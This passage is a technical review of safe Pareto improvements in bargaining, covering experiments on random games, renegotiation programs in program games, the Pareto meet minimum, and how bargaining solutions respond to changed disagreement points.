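To compare kinds of commitment, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games for each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in total. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They then removed the strictly dominated actions and searched for an SPI on each reduced game.

The simplest commitment tested is an agreement on a single outcome, or a single lottery over outcomes, that is at least as good for both players as anything that could happen by default. The other families tested are Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier token games and new instructions to delegates, as in the Demand Game. The tests also covered versions with payments, token games in which players can burn utility, and instructions that contain several copies of an action. Copies help because delegates can treat them as different moves even though they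 have the same real effect.

The welfare gain in the table is the average increase in the two players' total payoff from the best SPI, if every outcome that remains after removing dominated actions is equally likely:

| Kind of commitment | Games with an SPI | Mean welfare gain | Games with an SPI under mixed dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.0% |
| Single agreement with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 13.8% |
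| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 51.6% |
| New instructions | 6.4% | 0.042 | 8.5% |
| New instructions with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| New instructions with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 18.1% |

Payments help token games far more than the other two families. The mean gain rises only about threefold, less than the frequency of SPIs does, so the additional SPIs tend to bring smaller gains. The results were similar when Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew the payoffs from a normal distribution instead.

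The last column uses a stronger assumption about which actions capable players avoid. Suppose action A always pays 1, while B pays 3 against one of the opponent's two moves and 0 against the other, and C does the reverse. Neither B nor C always beats A, but a coin toss between them pays 1.5 on average against either move. Under mixed dominance, players avoid any action that such a lottery beats on average whatever the opponent does. In the table, this assumption raises the frequency of SPIs by a relative amount ranging from 11% for token games with payments to 54% for token games with burning.

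Removing more actions generally makes SPIs easier to find, because fewer default outcomes remain to be improved. But it can also eliminate an SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a game that mixed dominance reduces to a single outcome, which is the best in the game for both players, so nothing can improve on it. If the players might still take the other actions, agreeing on that outcome would be an SPI.

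A single agreement is enough for an SPI in 7.5% of games. Ordinary token games, which can do everything a single agreement can, achieve one in 9.0%. So in about 83% of the games where a token SPI exists, the players could simply have agreed on one outcome. If players can pay each other, this share falls to about 22% (own calculations). The experiment therefore shows the value of token games mainly when payments are possible.

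### How hard the choice is

Even when SPIs exist, the players may find it hard to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore sorted the games by the bargaining problem that each kind of commitment creates. In some games, only one player can gain from any SPI. In others, both can gain and prefer the same one. A real bargaining problem arises when both can gain but prefer different SPIs.

For these real bargaining problems, they measured what share of its largest possible gain a player gets in two cases: when the other player gets its favourite SPI, and under the Nash solution. The figures are averages over both players:

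| Kind of commitment | Only one can gain | Same favourite | Real bargaining problem | Share if the other chooses | Share at the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreement | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 14% | 67% |
| Single agreement with payments | 0% | 4.7% | 5.4% | 10% | 55% |
| Token game | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 14% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 9% | 62% |
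| New instructions | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| New instructions with copied actions | 0% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 75% | 92% |
| New instructions with payments | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% | 7% | 54% |

The first three columns give percentages of all games, and the remaining games have no SPI. New instructions without payments cause the fewest disputes. Only about 3% of the games in which they allow an SPI lead to a real bargaining problem, or 9% with copied actions, compared with about 35% for single agreements and ordinary token games (own calculations). However, new instructions require each party to convince the other that its delegate's goals have changed, which token games don't require.

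The column on what a player gets when the other chooses also shows how much a player gives up by following Oesterheld and Conitzer's compliant instruction (own interpretation). With new instructions of the kind they studied, a compliant player keeps nearly half of its largest possible gain on average, so it gives up relatively little by following their advice. With token games it keeps 15%, and payments reduce this to 9%. Complying is still better than having no SPI, but a player has much more reason to hold out for the SPI it prefers than it does with the new instructions.

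Payments make the choice harder because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. If the players were only dividing a fixed sum, the Nash solution would give each of them half of its largest possible gain. With payments, the average share is 54% for new instructions and 55% for single agreements, so bargaining over these SPIs is close to dividing a sum of money. In the running example with A's threat and payments from B, the Nash replacement gives A 7.5 of a possible 15 units and B 7.5 of a possible 10. The average share is 62.5%, close to the 62% for token games with payments (own calculations).

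A third of all games allow token SPIs with payments that benefit only one player, which is 71% of the games where token SPIs with payments exist. Payments do not always let players share the gain, because a fee can make the arrangement unsafe. In the version of Chicken where Player 1 gets 6 for daring alone, Player 1 could offer Player 2 a small fee for taking part. But the token game does not raise that payoff of 6, so if Player 1 would have dared alone by default, the fee would leave it worse off and the arrangement would no longer be safe (own analysis). Player 1 might still choose to pay if it thinks a clash likely enough.

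Sauerberg and Oesterheld repeated the measurement with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the egalitarian solution and the rule that maximises the total gain. The average share barely depended on the rule. For each kind of commitment, the four averages in a given game typically lay within about six percentage points of each other, and within about 0.1 points for new instructions or single agreements with payments.

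The players could still disagree strongly about the rule even where the experiment finds almost no difference, because an average over both players can hide a transfer from one to the other. In the running example, the Nash solution gives A 50% of its largest gain and B 75%, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each 60%. Switching from the Nash to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lowers the average by only 2.5 percentage points, but it raises A's share by 10 points and lowers B's by 15 (own calculations).

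### Random games and real disputes

Testing every kind of commitment on the same 350,000 random games makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how often SPIs exist in real disputes. In the experiment, the two players' payoffs from an outcome are independent, whereas in a territorial dispute one side's gain is usually the other's loss, and war is bad for both. A sample of such disputes could have many more games like Chicken and inefficient clashes to improve on, but also more efficient outcomes that an SPI has to leave alone (own analysis).

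The percentages also depend on the size of the games. Larger random games have fewer dominated actions, and most kinds of SPI need outcomes that the players would not reach by default, so adding larger games would probably lower most of the averages. Sauerberg and Oesterheld chose 9×9 as the upper limit more or less arbitrarily, partly because the results become less interesting as fewer games can be reduced.

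The figures on bargaining problems also assume that both players consider every remaining outcome equally likely, and that each knows what every SPI is worth to the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this simplification a rough proxy. As Chicken with Concede shows, two players who favour the same SPI when they assume equal likelihood may want opposite SPIs if each expects to prevail. Players who each expect to prevail are also the most likely to clash, so the experiment may understate how hard the choice is where an SPI would help most (own analysis).

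However, the method probably understates how often new instructions can help. The SPI in the Demand Game works because an unarmed demand against unarmed restraint has exactly the same payoffs as the armed version, as does restraint by both sides. Independent random payoffs almost never match exactly, so this experiment would almost never generate a game like the desert dispute. In real disputes such matches may be common, since two ways of reaching the same division can be equally good for both sides (own analysis).

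## What renegotiation can guarantee each party

A party that accepts whatever SPI the other side asks for avoids a dispute over SPIs, but it may end up with very little. DiGiovanni and colleagues looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on such acceptance. They asked which improvements two parties would each offer if each cared only about its own expected payoff. They found that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, even if they never agree on a particular SPI.

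Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that the parties cannot assign probabilities to how their delegates will play. Here, each party has beliefs about what the other will do and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. An SPI must therefore appeal to a party that trusts its own probability estimates, which may be wrong.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that takes the other's code as input and returns an action in an ordinary game. Each program is therefore a commitment that depends on the other side's commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer's matching instructions work this way. So does R. Preston McAfee's 1984 program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two rough real-world counterparts: climate bills that bind a country only if other countries pass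 matching ones, and blockchain contracts that depend on other contracts.

Programs that read each other's code can still fail to coordinate, because each player chooses a program before seeing the other's. In the Scheduling Game, two people have AI assistants that must agree on a time to meet. Slot 1 gives payoffs of (3, 1), Slot 2 gives (1, 3) and Slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants name different slots, both people get 0. Suppose each person expects the other to submit a program that gives way to a stubborn opponent but otherwise insists on its own favourite slot. Each person's best reply is a program that always names their own favourite. If both do this, one assistant names Slot 1, the other names Slot 2, and both people get 0.

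In a subjective equilibrium, each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this concept instead of Nash equilibrium to study players who misjudge each other.

### The renegotiation program step by step

In this setting, an SPI is a transformation that replaces each party's program with a new one, and its guarantee must hold whatever programs the parties start with.

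A renegotiation program achieves this by adding a fallback to an existing program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the default program. The fallback comes from a renegotiation function, which assigns to every outcome another that is at least as good for both parties. In the running example, let A's default program demand 7 units and B's demand 5, so that a clash gives (0, 0). Let A's renegotiation function replace (0, 0) with (3, 2). A's renegotiation program then works as follows:

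1. It checks whether B's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs A's default program against B's program and stops there.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other. Here they demand 7 and 5, which leads to (0, 0).
3. It looks up what each side's renegotiation function would put in place of that outcome.
4. If both functions give the same result, it carries out A's part. If B's function also gives (3, 2), A takes three units and leaves two for B.
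5. If the functions give different results, it acts as the default program would have. If B's function gives (2, 3), the demands of 7 and 5 stand and both parties get nothing.

The fallback never affects a successful deal. If B's default program had demanded only 3, step 2 would have led to (7, 3). That outcome is efficient, so no renegotiation function can change its payoffs.

Unlike an ordinary token game, the renegotiation program can improve on this clash. It reads from the code what both sides would have done, so it can change the result without the parties having to play a new game.

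### When a party prefers to renegotiate

A might still refuse to submit such a program for fear of weakening its position. To see whether this fear is justified, A can compare its default program with the same program plus a fallback, for each kind of program that B might submit:

- If B's program does not renegotiate, A's default program runs as before. A gets the same payoff, provided that B's program does not treat A differently because of the fallback.
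- If B's program renegotiates but proposes a different fallback, both sides act on their defaults and A again gets the same payoff.
- If B's program proposes the same fallback, A gets at least as much as before and possibly more.

Adding the fallback therefore never makes A worse off, whatever probabilities A assigns to B's programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding a fallback to each program that lacks one turns any subjective equilibrium into another subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs. To conclude that the parties will renegotiate, they also assume that an otherwise indifferent party prefers the program with more opportunities to coordinate.

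The proof requires each party to be certain that the other will not punish renegotiation. This means that if the two programs do not renegotiate with each other, B's program must respond to A's renegotiation program as it would to A's default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that B would respond differently to A's two programs when both behave the same way towards B.

However, even a small doubt can cancel the benefit of renegotiating. Suppose A expects a clash 10% of the time and expects the fallbacks to match in half of those cases. The fallback of (3, 2) then adds 0.15 units to A's average payoff. If some programs would give in to a demand for 7 but not to anyone who renegotiates, about a 2% chance of meeting such a program would cancel this gain (own calculations).

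### Naming a set instead of a single outcome

The basic renegotiation program has its own SPI selection problem because it fails if A proposes (3, 2) and B proposes (2, 3). DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each party name a set of acceptable outcomes. The outcomes that appear in both sets form the agreement set. If the agreement set is not empty, a selection function known to both parties picks an outcome from it that no other outcome in the set improves on.

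In the running example, A might accept any improvement on a clash that gives B at most 3 units, while B accepts any improvement that gives A at most 5. The best outcome that both accept is (5, 3). It wastes two units, but the parties reach it even though neither proposed it. If A had named only (7, 3) and B only (5, 5), they would have got nothing (own calculations).

By accepting a set of outcomes, a party can also settle for less with a stubborn opponent and keep the chance of getting more from a generous one. In the Scheduling Game, the first player can accept Slot 1 and every outcome that is worse for both players. If the second player also accepts Slot 1, the first player gets Slot 1, its favourite. If not, the two players' sets may still overlap at an outcome better than no meeting.

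DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the parties do not need another negotiation to choose the selection function, because a party can offset an unfavourable function by changing the set of outcomes it names. In the extreme case, if both name the same single outcome, every selection function picks it. Each party should therefore expect to do equally well under any selection function, so they only need to settle on the same one, much as they need a common programming language. This argument assumes that the parties adjust their sets fully when the function changes.

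The later results require one more property, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call transitivity. If the agreement set gains outcomes that are at least as good for both parties as the rule's original choice, the rule's new choice must also be at least as good for both as the original. In the running example, picking the outcome with the highest product of payoffs has this property if ties go to the outcome with the larger total. The Nash solution can therefore serve as the selection function inside an SPI. A party that considers the Nash solution unfair can still limit its effect through the set that party names (own analysis).

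### Why the sets must depend on the other program

When the agreement set is fixed, adding a fallback option can lower a player's payoff. In the Scheduling Game, suppose the second player would accept a coin toss between Slot 1 and no meeting, which is worth (1.5, 0.5) on average. The first player would like to add Slot 3, worth (1, 1), in case an opponent refuses the coin toss. But if both options are in the agreement set, the selection function may choose Slot 3, which gives the first player 0.5 less than the coin toss does on average (own example, adapted from one in the paper).

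DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let a party's set depend on how the other program chooses its own, an approach they call conditional set-valued renegotiation. The floor depends on this approach. With it, the first player can add Slot 3 only against opponents with whom it would otherwise reach no agreement.

### The Pareto meet minimum

The floor is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), the pair made of each party's lowest payoff among efficient outcomes. If E is the set of efficient outcomes,

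PMM = (lowest a in E, lowest b in E).

In the running example, the efficient outcomes that leave both parties at or above 0 run from (4, 6) to (10, 0). A's lowest payoff on this line is 4 and B's is 0, so the PMM is (4, 0) (own calculation). A party's floor is what it would get if it accepted the most the other could demand. The outcome would be (4, 6) if A gave in this way and (10, 0) if B did.

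The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the opposite pair, the ideal point, which collects each party's best payoff. On a graph of the running example, the PMM (4, 0) and the ideal point (10, 6) are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the efficient outcomes form the diagonal between the other two corners. The table shows how both points change with the amount that B can use (own calculations):

| Most that B can use | PMM | Ideal point |
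|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| 8 | 2, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 6 | 4, 0 | 10, 6 |
| 4 | 6, 0 | 10, 4 |

The parties cannot reach the ideal point, because the best outcome for one is the worst for the other. They can reach the PMM, but doing so wastes the gains between it and the frontier, which are six units in the main version of the example. Neither point requires comparing A's gains with B's, since a change of units changes a party's best and worst payoffs in the same way. Both points depend only on the ends of the frontier, so B's limit helps A in both cases, by raising A's floor and by lowering the most B can get.

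If both parties could use all ten units, the PMM would be (0, 0), which is no better than a harmless clash, so the guarantee would matter only if a clash did damage. *Update for readers*, the researchers' summary of their own paper, describes two countries that can split a territory worth 100 in any way, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. The PMM is again (0, 0), so each country is guaranteed at least what it would get by giving up the whole territory.

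If A threatens to cut off B's supplies, failed talks lead to (−1, −4). The PMM is still (4, 0), because carrying out the threat harms both parties and so adds no efficient outcome. Falling back to the PMM would raise A's payoff after failed talks by five units and B's by four. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, however, the same threat reduces B's share of the deal (own analysis).

This protection depends on which deals count as feasible. If B can hand over units of its own, and every deal B would accept to avoid the harm counts as feasible, the efficient outcomes extend to (14, −4). B's floor then falls to −4, the payoff B would get if the threat were carried out. An option can lower a party's floor even if that party would never choose it. In Chicken, the Concede action lowers Player 2's floor from 1 to 0. The parties could raise the floor by ruling out extreme divisions in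 advance, but they would have to bargain over which ones (own analysis and calculations).

### Why each party would go that far

The argument depends on what a party can safely add to its set. Take the version with A's threat, where a failure gives (−1, −4) and B cannot pay extra. A can add every outcome that gives B exactly 0 and A between 4 and 10. B can add every outcome that gives A exactly 4 and B between 0 and 6. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these additions the Pareto meet projections of the failure. In general, if the other party's payoff would be below its floor, a party's projection raises it to that floor and no further. The party itself gets at least its own floor and never less than it would have had.

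A can then compare its original program with one that adds the projection:

- If B's set contains none of the added outcomes, nothing changes.
- If the parties would have agreed anyway, transitivity ensures that the new agreement is at least as good for both.
- If they would not have agreed, the result is now an outcome from the projection, which is better for A than the failure.

So A does at least as well with the extended program, and the same reasoning applies to B. Once both have extended their programs, both sets contain (4, 0), where the two projections meet, so the agreement set is no longer empty and the parties get at least (4, 0). For example, if A would otherwise accept only (7, 3) as a fallback and B only (5, 5), the extended sets overlap only at (4, 0) (own calculation).

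The theorem states that if a subjective equilibrium gives some party less than its floor, replacing every program with its extended version yields another subjective equilibrium. The beliefs stay the same, and everyone gets at least the floor. It holds for any number of players and relies on these conditions:

- The players can vary their actions continuously, so that the projections exist.
- The selection function is transitive.
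- Each player is certain that a program which never renegotiates responds to these programs as it would to their defaults.
- Each player is certain that the others will not punish the extension. If a player adds its projection, the others may respond only by adding outcomes from that same projection to their own sets.

Each party stops at the projection because a more generous fallback could reward the other side for refusing a deal. If A offered (5, 5) as a fallback, B could refuse a deal of (7, 3), let the talks fail and collect 5 units instead of 3. A fallback that gives B 0 offers no such reward, because B could get as much by conceding everything. DiGiovanni's rough intuition for the result is that a party creates no perverse incentive if it is willing to fall back only on outcomes no better for the other side than complete concession. Each party offers a range of such outcomes, so they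 can find a common one without agreeing on it in advance.

The theorem shows that each party weakly prefers the extension, so a party may gain nothing from it. If a clash gives (0, 0), B gets 0 from either the clash or the fallback of (4, 0), and accepts the fallback only because of a tie-breaking rule. With A's threat in place, B would get −4 from the clash and 0 from the fallback, so B strictly prefers to accept (own analysis).

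A similar argument would show that A loses nothing by adding only its favourite outcome, (10, 0). If B likewise added only (4, 6), the sets would not overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that a party choosing between programs with equal expected payoffs would plausibly pick the one that accepts more outcomes. The floor therefore depends on both what the parties believe and how they break ties.

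### Where the floor comes from

The PMM predates SPIs. Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, studied two players who know each other's payoffs and talk before they play a game. If they talk for long enough and reach an equilibrium, each gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient Nash equilibria. In the demand game for the running example, every efficient division is an equilibrium, so the minimum payoffs Rabin's result guarantees are also (4, 0) (own calculation).

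As DiGiovanni and colleagues note, Rabin obtained this guarantee for players who know each other's strategies apart from any randomisation. He showed that it fails under a weaker solution concept without this assumption. DiGiovanni and colleagues recover the guarantee for players with mistaken beliefs, but they need the assumptions about punishment and programs that can read each other. Vasco Santos had found results like Rabin's for players who take turns making announcements.

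Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related procedure in 2013 for agents with different notions of fairness. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, his procedure also guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it, but he did not prove that each agent would choose to use it.

### Why no better guarantee follows

At (4, 0), six units go to waste, and both parties would prefer (5, 5), but each may have good reason not to offer it. Suppose each thinks that the other will either accept any improvement on a clash or go no further than its own projection, and that the selection function picks the highest product of payoffs. If B accepts any improvement, A gets all ten units by offering only its projection, but only 5 if it adds (5, 5). If B goes no further than its projection, adding (5, 5) changes nothing, because B accepts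 only outcomes that give A exactly 4. A therefore never gains by adding (5, 5). The same is true for B, whose payoff could fall from 6 to 5. Both stop at their projections and end up at (4, 0) (own construction).

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that repeated renegotiation, with each result becoming the starting point for the next round, cannot guarantee more either. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, there are beliefs under which the parties improve their result in every round and still finish within that margin of the PMM. The proof covers games with conflicting interests in which no outcome gives two players their best payoff at once.

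The parties make such slow progress because each expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round. In the running example, A might expect to finish at (9.9, 0.1) after conceding a total of 0.1 units to B, while B might expect to finish at (4.1, 5.9) after conceding 0.1 units to A. If each raises its offer by 0.01 units per round for ten rounds, they finish at (4.1, 0.1), and each gets far less than it expected (own calculations).

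These results show that the assumptions do not guarantee more than the PMM. The parties may still do better, because with other beliefs their sets may overlap on the efficient frontier.

### A flaw in the proof

Lukas Finnveden pointed out a problem with assuming that nobody punishes the extension. The extended program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of renegotiation program, even one that bargains harder because of the offer. *Update for readers* concedes that this makes the argument "pretty questionable".

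In the running example, A's extension can backfire by making B more willing to gamble. With A's threat in place, suppose B knows A will accept (7, 3) as a fallback and hopes A will also accept (4, 6). The selection function would pick (7, 3) if both sides accepted it, so B has to exclude it to have a chance of 6 units. Without the extension, a wrong guess leaves B with −4, so B gains from gambling only if A is more than 70% likely to accept (4, 6). With the extension, a wrong guess leaves B with 0, and the threshold falls to 50%. If B gambles and loses, A gets 4 units instead of 7 (own calculations).

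A's fallback still gives B no more than complete concession would, so the earlier intuition is correct but incomplete. B was choosing between a compromise and a gamble, and the extension made the gamble less risky.

The proposed repair is for A to add its projection only if B's program does not restrict its own set in response. An opponent that bargained harder because of the fallback would then lose the fallback, which would remove the reason to bargain harder. *Update for readers* describes this repair as promising but uncertain. DiGiovanni's research agenda says that the change appears straightforward but still needs formal confirmation. The theorem holds under its stated assumptions, but until the repair is confirmed, the extended programs themselves can give opponents a reason to violate one of those assumptions.

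A conditional offer would not remove every reason for punishment. The repair depends on parties setting their demands using detailed information about each other's programs. A party that fears exploitation might prefer a cruder test, such as whether its opponent uses SPIs at all. As DiGiovanni notes, an agent that refuses to use SPIs could then bargain harder against everyone who uses them.

### Commitments, counterfactuals and information

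The proof also assumes that the parties commit simultaneously and independently. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this requires each party either to believe that its own choice of program gives almost no evidence about the other's choice, or to ignore such evidence when it decides. If A could announce its program first, it might choose one for its effect on B rather than as a reply to what B is likely to have chosen. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not need simultaneous commitment, but considers the question open.

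Each party must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. To rely on B's fallback, A needs to know that B would have demanded 5 units even if A had not been willing to renegotiate. Seeing B demand 5 is not enough, because B might have demanded only 4 from an opponent without a fallback. A can check this by reading a program's code, but usually can't learn it from a government's or a company's plans. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might help. If B hands the dispute to a delegate that really cares about the surrogate goal, A could check the delegate's goals instead of predicting its behaviour in every hypothetical case.

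Finally, the result assumes that the players know every payoff and can read each other's code perfectly. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that programs that disclose private information conditionally could extend it to players who do not know each other's payoffs. They leave imperfectly readable programs to future work. The result therefore shows that self-interested parties with enough transparency could secure a payoff floor without agreeing on a fair division, but it does not yet show that existing institutions or AI systems have that transparency.

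## Whether a safer failure changes the demands

An SPI that makes failure less harmful works only if the parties keep bargaining as if failure were as bad as before. If they let the safer failure influence their demands, it becomes their new disagreement point. The deal may then change, which can leave a party worse off than without the SPI.

### The safer failure as a new disagreement point

In the running example, disagreement gives (0, 0). If A and B agree to fall back on the PMM, (4, 0), when talks fail, this is a Pareto improvement on (0, 0), because A gains four units and B loses nothing. Starting from (4, 0), the parties can divide six more units between them in any way, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each party three, for an outcome of (7, 3). B's share falls to 3 units, from 5 under the Nash solution or 3.75 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The new fallback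 therefore leaves B worse off if talks succeed and no better off if they fail (own calculations).

B has more to gain if A threatens to cut off its supplies. Falling back on (4, 0) raises B's payoff after a failure from −4 to 0, while B's share under the Nash solution falls only from 3.5 to 3. B gains on average if talks fail more than one time in nine (own calculation). But to accept the fallback on these grounds, B has to estimate how often talks fail.

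A one-sided improvement can hurt the threatener instead. B's surrogate goal changed the failure outcome from (−1, −4) to (−1, 0). If B's delegate bargained with the real failure outcome in mind, the Nash solution would move from (6.5, 3.5) to (4.5, 5.5), and A would do better to threaten the supplies after all (own calculation). *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) makes this kind of response an axiom, disagreement point monotonicity, under which a party's share must rise whenever its own disagreement payoff rises. For two parties, the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies this axiom, IIA and some standard conditions.

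One advantage of moving to (4, 0) is that the parties no longer clash over which solution to use. A's Kalai-Smorodinsky claim of 6.25 units and B's Nash claim of 5 were incompatible, but from (4, 0) both solutions give the same division. B gets two units fewer than the five it claimed. The two solutions agree here because the frontier is straight, and they could still differ on a curved one (own analysis).

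### Improvements that leave the deal unchanged

An improvement does not change the Nash solution if the new failure outcome lies on the straight line between the old one and the solution. At the Nash solution, the ratio of the parties' gains over failure matches the rate at which they can trade payoffs along the frontier. Moving the failure outcome part of the way towards the solution shrinks both gains by the same percentage, so their ratio does not change. In the running example, a failure worth (2, 2) still leads to (5, 5).

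Peters and van Damme (1991), in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, made this property an axiom. With it and other axioms, most of which also concern changes in the disagreement point, they characterised the Nash solution without IIA. So someone who doubts IIA can still defend the Nash solution by arguing that a partial step towards a deal should not change the deal.

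The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution behaves differently, as the table shows (own calculations):

| Failure outcome | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 5 | 6.25, 3.75 |
| (2, 2) | 5, 5 | 5.6, 4.4 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 5.5, 4.5 | 5.93, 4.07 |
| (2.25, 0.75) | 5.75, 4.25 | 6.25, 3.75 |
| (3, 2) | 5.5, 4.5 | 5.78, 4.22 |
| (4, 0) | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |

Moving the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (2.5, 1.5) lowers A's payoff by about a third of a unit, even though the new point lies on the line from (0, 0) to the original Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Once B is sure of 1.5 units, the most A can get drops from 10 to 8.5. The most B can get stays at 6, because B's own limit already capped it there, so the solution moves in B's favour.

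The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at (6.25, 3.75) if failure is worth (2.25, 0.75) instead of (0, 0), but the Nash solution changes. No improvement on (0, 0) leaves both solutions unchanged, so if A bases its demand on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, any safer failure gives at least one of them a reason to revise its demand (own analysis).

A revision can also narrow the gap between the demands. With a failure worth (2, 2), A's claim falls to 5.6 while B's stays at 5, so the gap shrinks from 1.25 units to 0.6. But the parties can choose a neutral failure outcome only if they know which solution they would otherwise have used. They would then already know the deal, whereas an SPI is meant for parties who don't.

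### Settling a dispute in steps

Negotiators often settle part of a dispute and keep talking about the rest. The partial agreement then acts like a safer failure, because it determines what the parties have if the later talks collapse. Kalai (1977) used a condition called step-by-step negotiation to characterise the proportional solutions, which divide gains in a fixed ratio and include the egalitarian solution. As stated in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012), the condition applies when one feasible set contains another and both have the same disagreement point. It requires that the parties reach the same outcome whether they solve the larger problem directly or solve the smaller one first and use its solution as the disagreement point for the larger one.

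Suppose that A and B first divide four of their ten units. All three solutions give them (2, 2). From there, the egalitarian solution gives (5, 5), the same as if they had divided all ten units at once. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives (5.6, 4.4), so A loses 0.65 units by agreeing to settle part of the dispute early.

The Nash solution passes this test but fails others. If the first issue is worth up to 4 units to A and up to 2 to B, the Nash solution for that issue is (2, 1), and the final deal is (5.5, 4.5) instead of (5, 5). The egalitarian solution gives each party 1.33 units from the first issue, and the final deal is still (5, 5) (own calculations).

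Howard Raiffa's solution, proposed in 1951, makes the steps part of the rule. In its discrete version, the parties repeatedly move the disagreement point halfway towards the current ideal point. In the running example, the first step leads from (0, 0) to (5, 3). The ideal point is then (7, 5), so the second step leads to (6, 4), which is efficient (own calculation). *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions to the Bargaining Problem* describes Raiffa's solution as especially appealing as a model of how negotiations proceed.

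In the continuous version, which Peters and van Damme also characterised, the disagreement point moves towards the ideal point in infinitely small steps, and the ideal point shifts along the way. Parties who use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution follow this path if they keep locking in a little of the deal and recalculating. They finish at about (5.54, 4.46), which leaves A 0.71 units worse off than a single agreement would (own calculation). A therefore has a reason to insist that no part of the deal is binding until all of it is agreed.

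Anbarci and Sun (2013), in *Robustness of intermediate agreements and bargaining solutions*, consider gradual agreement normal in real life. They characterise the Nash, proportional and discrete Raiffa solutions using the ways each is robust to intermediate agreements that become the disagreement points for later bargaining. Trockel (2014), in *Robustness of intermediate agreements for the discrete Raiffa solution*, finds a counterexample to one of their propositions and proves a modified version.

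### Insurance while talks continue

Rachmilevitch's own axiom, interim improvement, comes closer to an SPI. Suppose two parties know what happens if talks fail, but not yet which of two feasible sets of deals, a smaller or a larger one, will be available. Talks could break down before they find out, so they would like a contract that gives both of them more if that happens. But if the contract also affected the eventual deal, they might bargain strategically over it and never sign. The axiom requires that some failure outcome exist that is better for both parties and leaves the deal unchanged whichever set turns out to be available.

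Rachmilevitch proves that the proportional solutions are the only ones that satisfy this axiom along with three mild conditions: no party gets less than its disagreement payoff, adding a constant to a party's payoffs shifts the solution by that constant, and small changes in the feasible set change the solution only slightly. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets the three conditions but not the axiom.

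An example shows why the Nash solution fails too. Suppose that, without B's limit, the parties can reach either any pair with a + b ≤ 10 or the larger set with a/2 + b ≤ 10. The Nash solution is (5, 5) in the smaller set and (10, 5) in the larger. A failure outcome that changes neither deal would have to lie on both the line from (0, 0) to (5, 5) and the line from (0, 0) to (10, 5), which meet only at (0, 0). The egalitarian solution picks (5, 5) and (6.67, 6.67), which lie on the same line from (0, 0), so a failure worth (2, 2) would change neither deal (own calculations).

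Rachmilevitch states more generally that no rule can satisfy both interim improvement and scale invariance if it also ignores deals that a party would find worse than disagreement. The printed proof uses rectangles and does not work as written, because a rule that always picks the far corner of a rectangle is unaffected by a better failure outcome. Two triangles like those above do yield the contradiction (own analysis).

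The result matters for SPIs because the isomorphism assumption about delegates resembles scale invariance. If delegates use a scale-invariant rule and take the safer failure into account, no improvement for both parties is neutral in every situation they might face. To make an SPI safe, the parties therefore have to stop the real failure outcome from influencing the demands at all, since choosing a particular failure outcome is not enough (own analysis).

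The axiom becomes easy to satisfy if the parties already know the feasible set. All the major solutions then allow some neutral improvement, such as (2.25, 0.75) for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the running example. But Rachmilevitch notes that these parties have nothing to wait for, so they do not face the risk that motivated the contract.

### Demanding more because failure costs less

Parties can respond to a safer failure even if they don't calculate bargaining solutions. Moral hazard occurs when people take more risks because they are insured against the consequences. In a bargaining model by Eric Rasmusen, parties choose how tough to be, and the one with the larger share is less inclined to be tough because it would lose more in a breakdown. An SPI reduces that loss, so it may weaken this reason for restraint.

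Suppose again that A claims 6.25 units and B claims 5. A party that gives way accepts what the other's claim leaves for it, and if both hold out, they get (0, 0). In the equilibrium in which both randomise, A holds out a quarter of the time and B a fifth of the time. Now let the parties replace (0, 0) with (3, 2), the wasteful fallback from earlier. The table compares what happens if they keep to their old behaviour with the new equilibrium (own calculations):

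| | No SPI | SPI, same behaviour | SPI, new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | 25% | 25% | 42% |
| **B holds out** | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| **Both hold out** | 5% | 5% | 16% |
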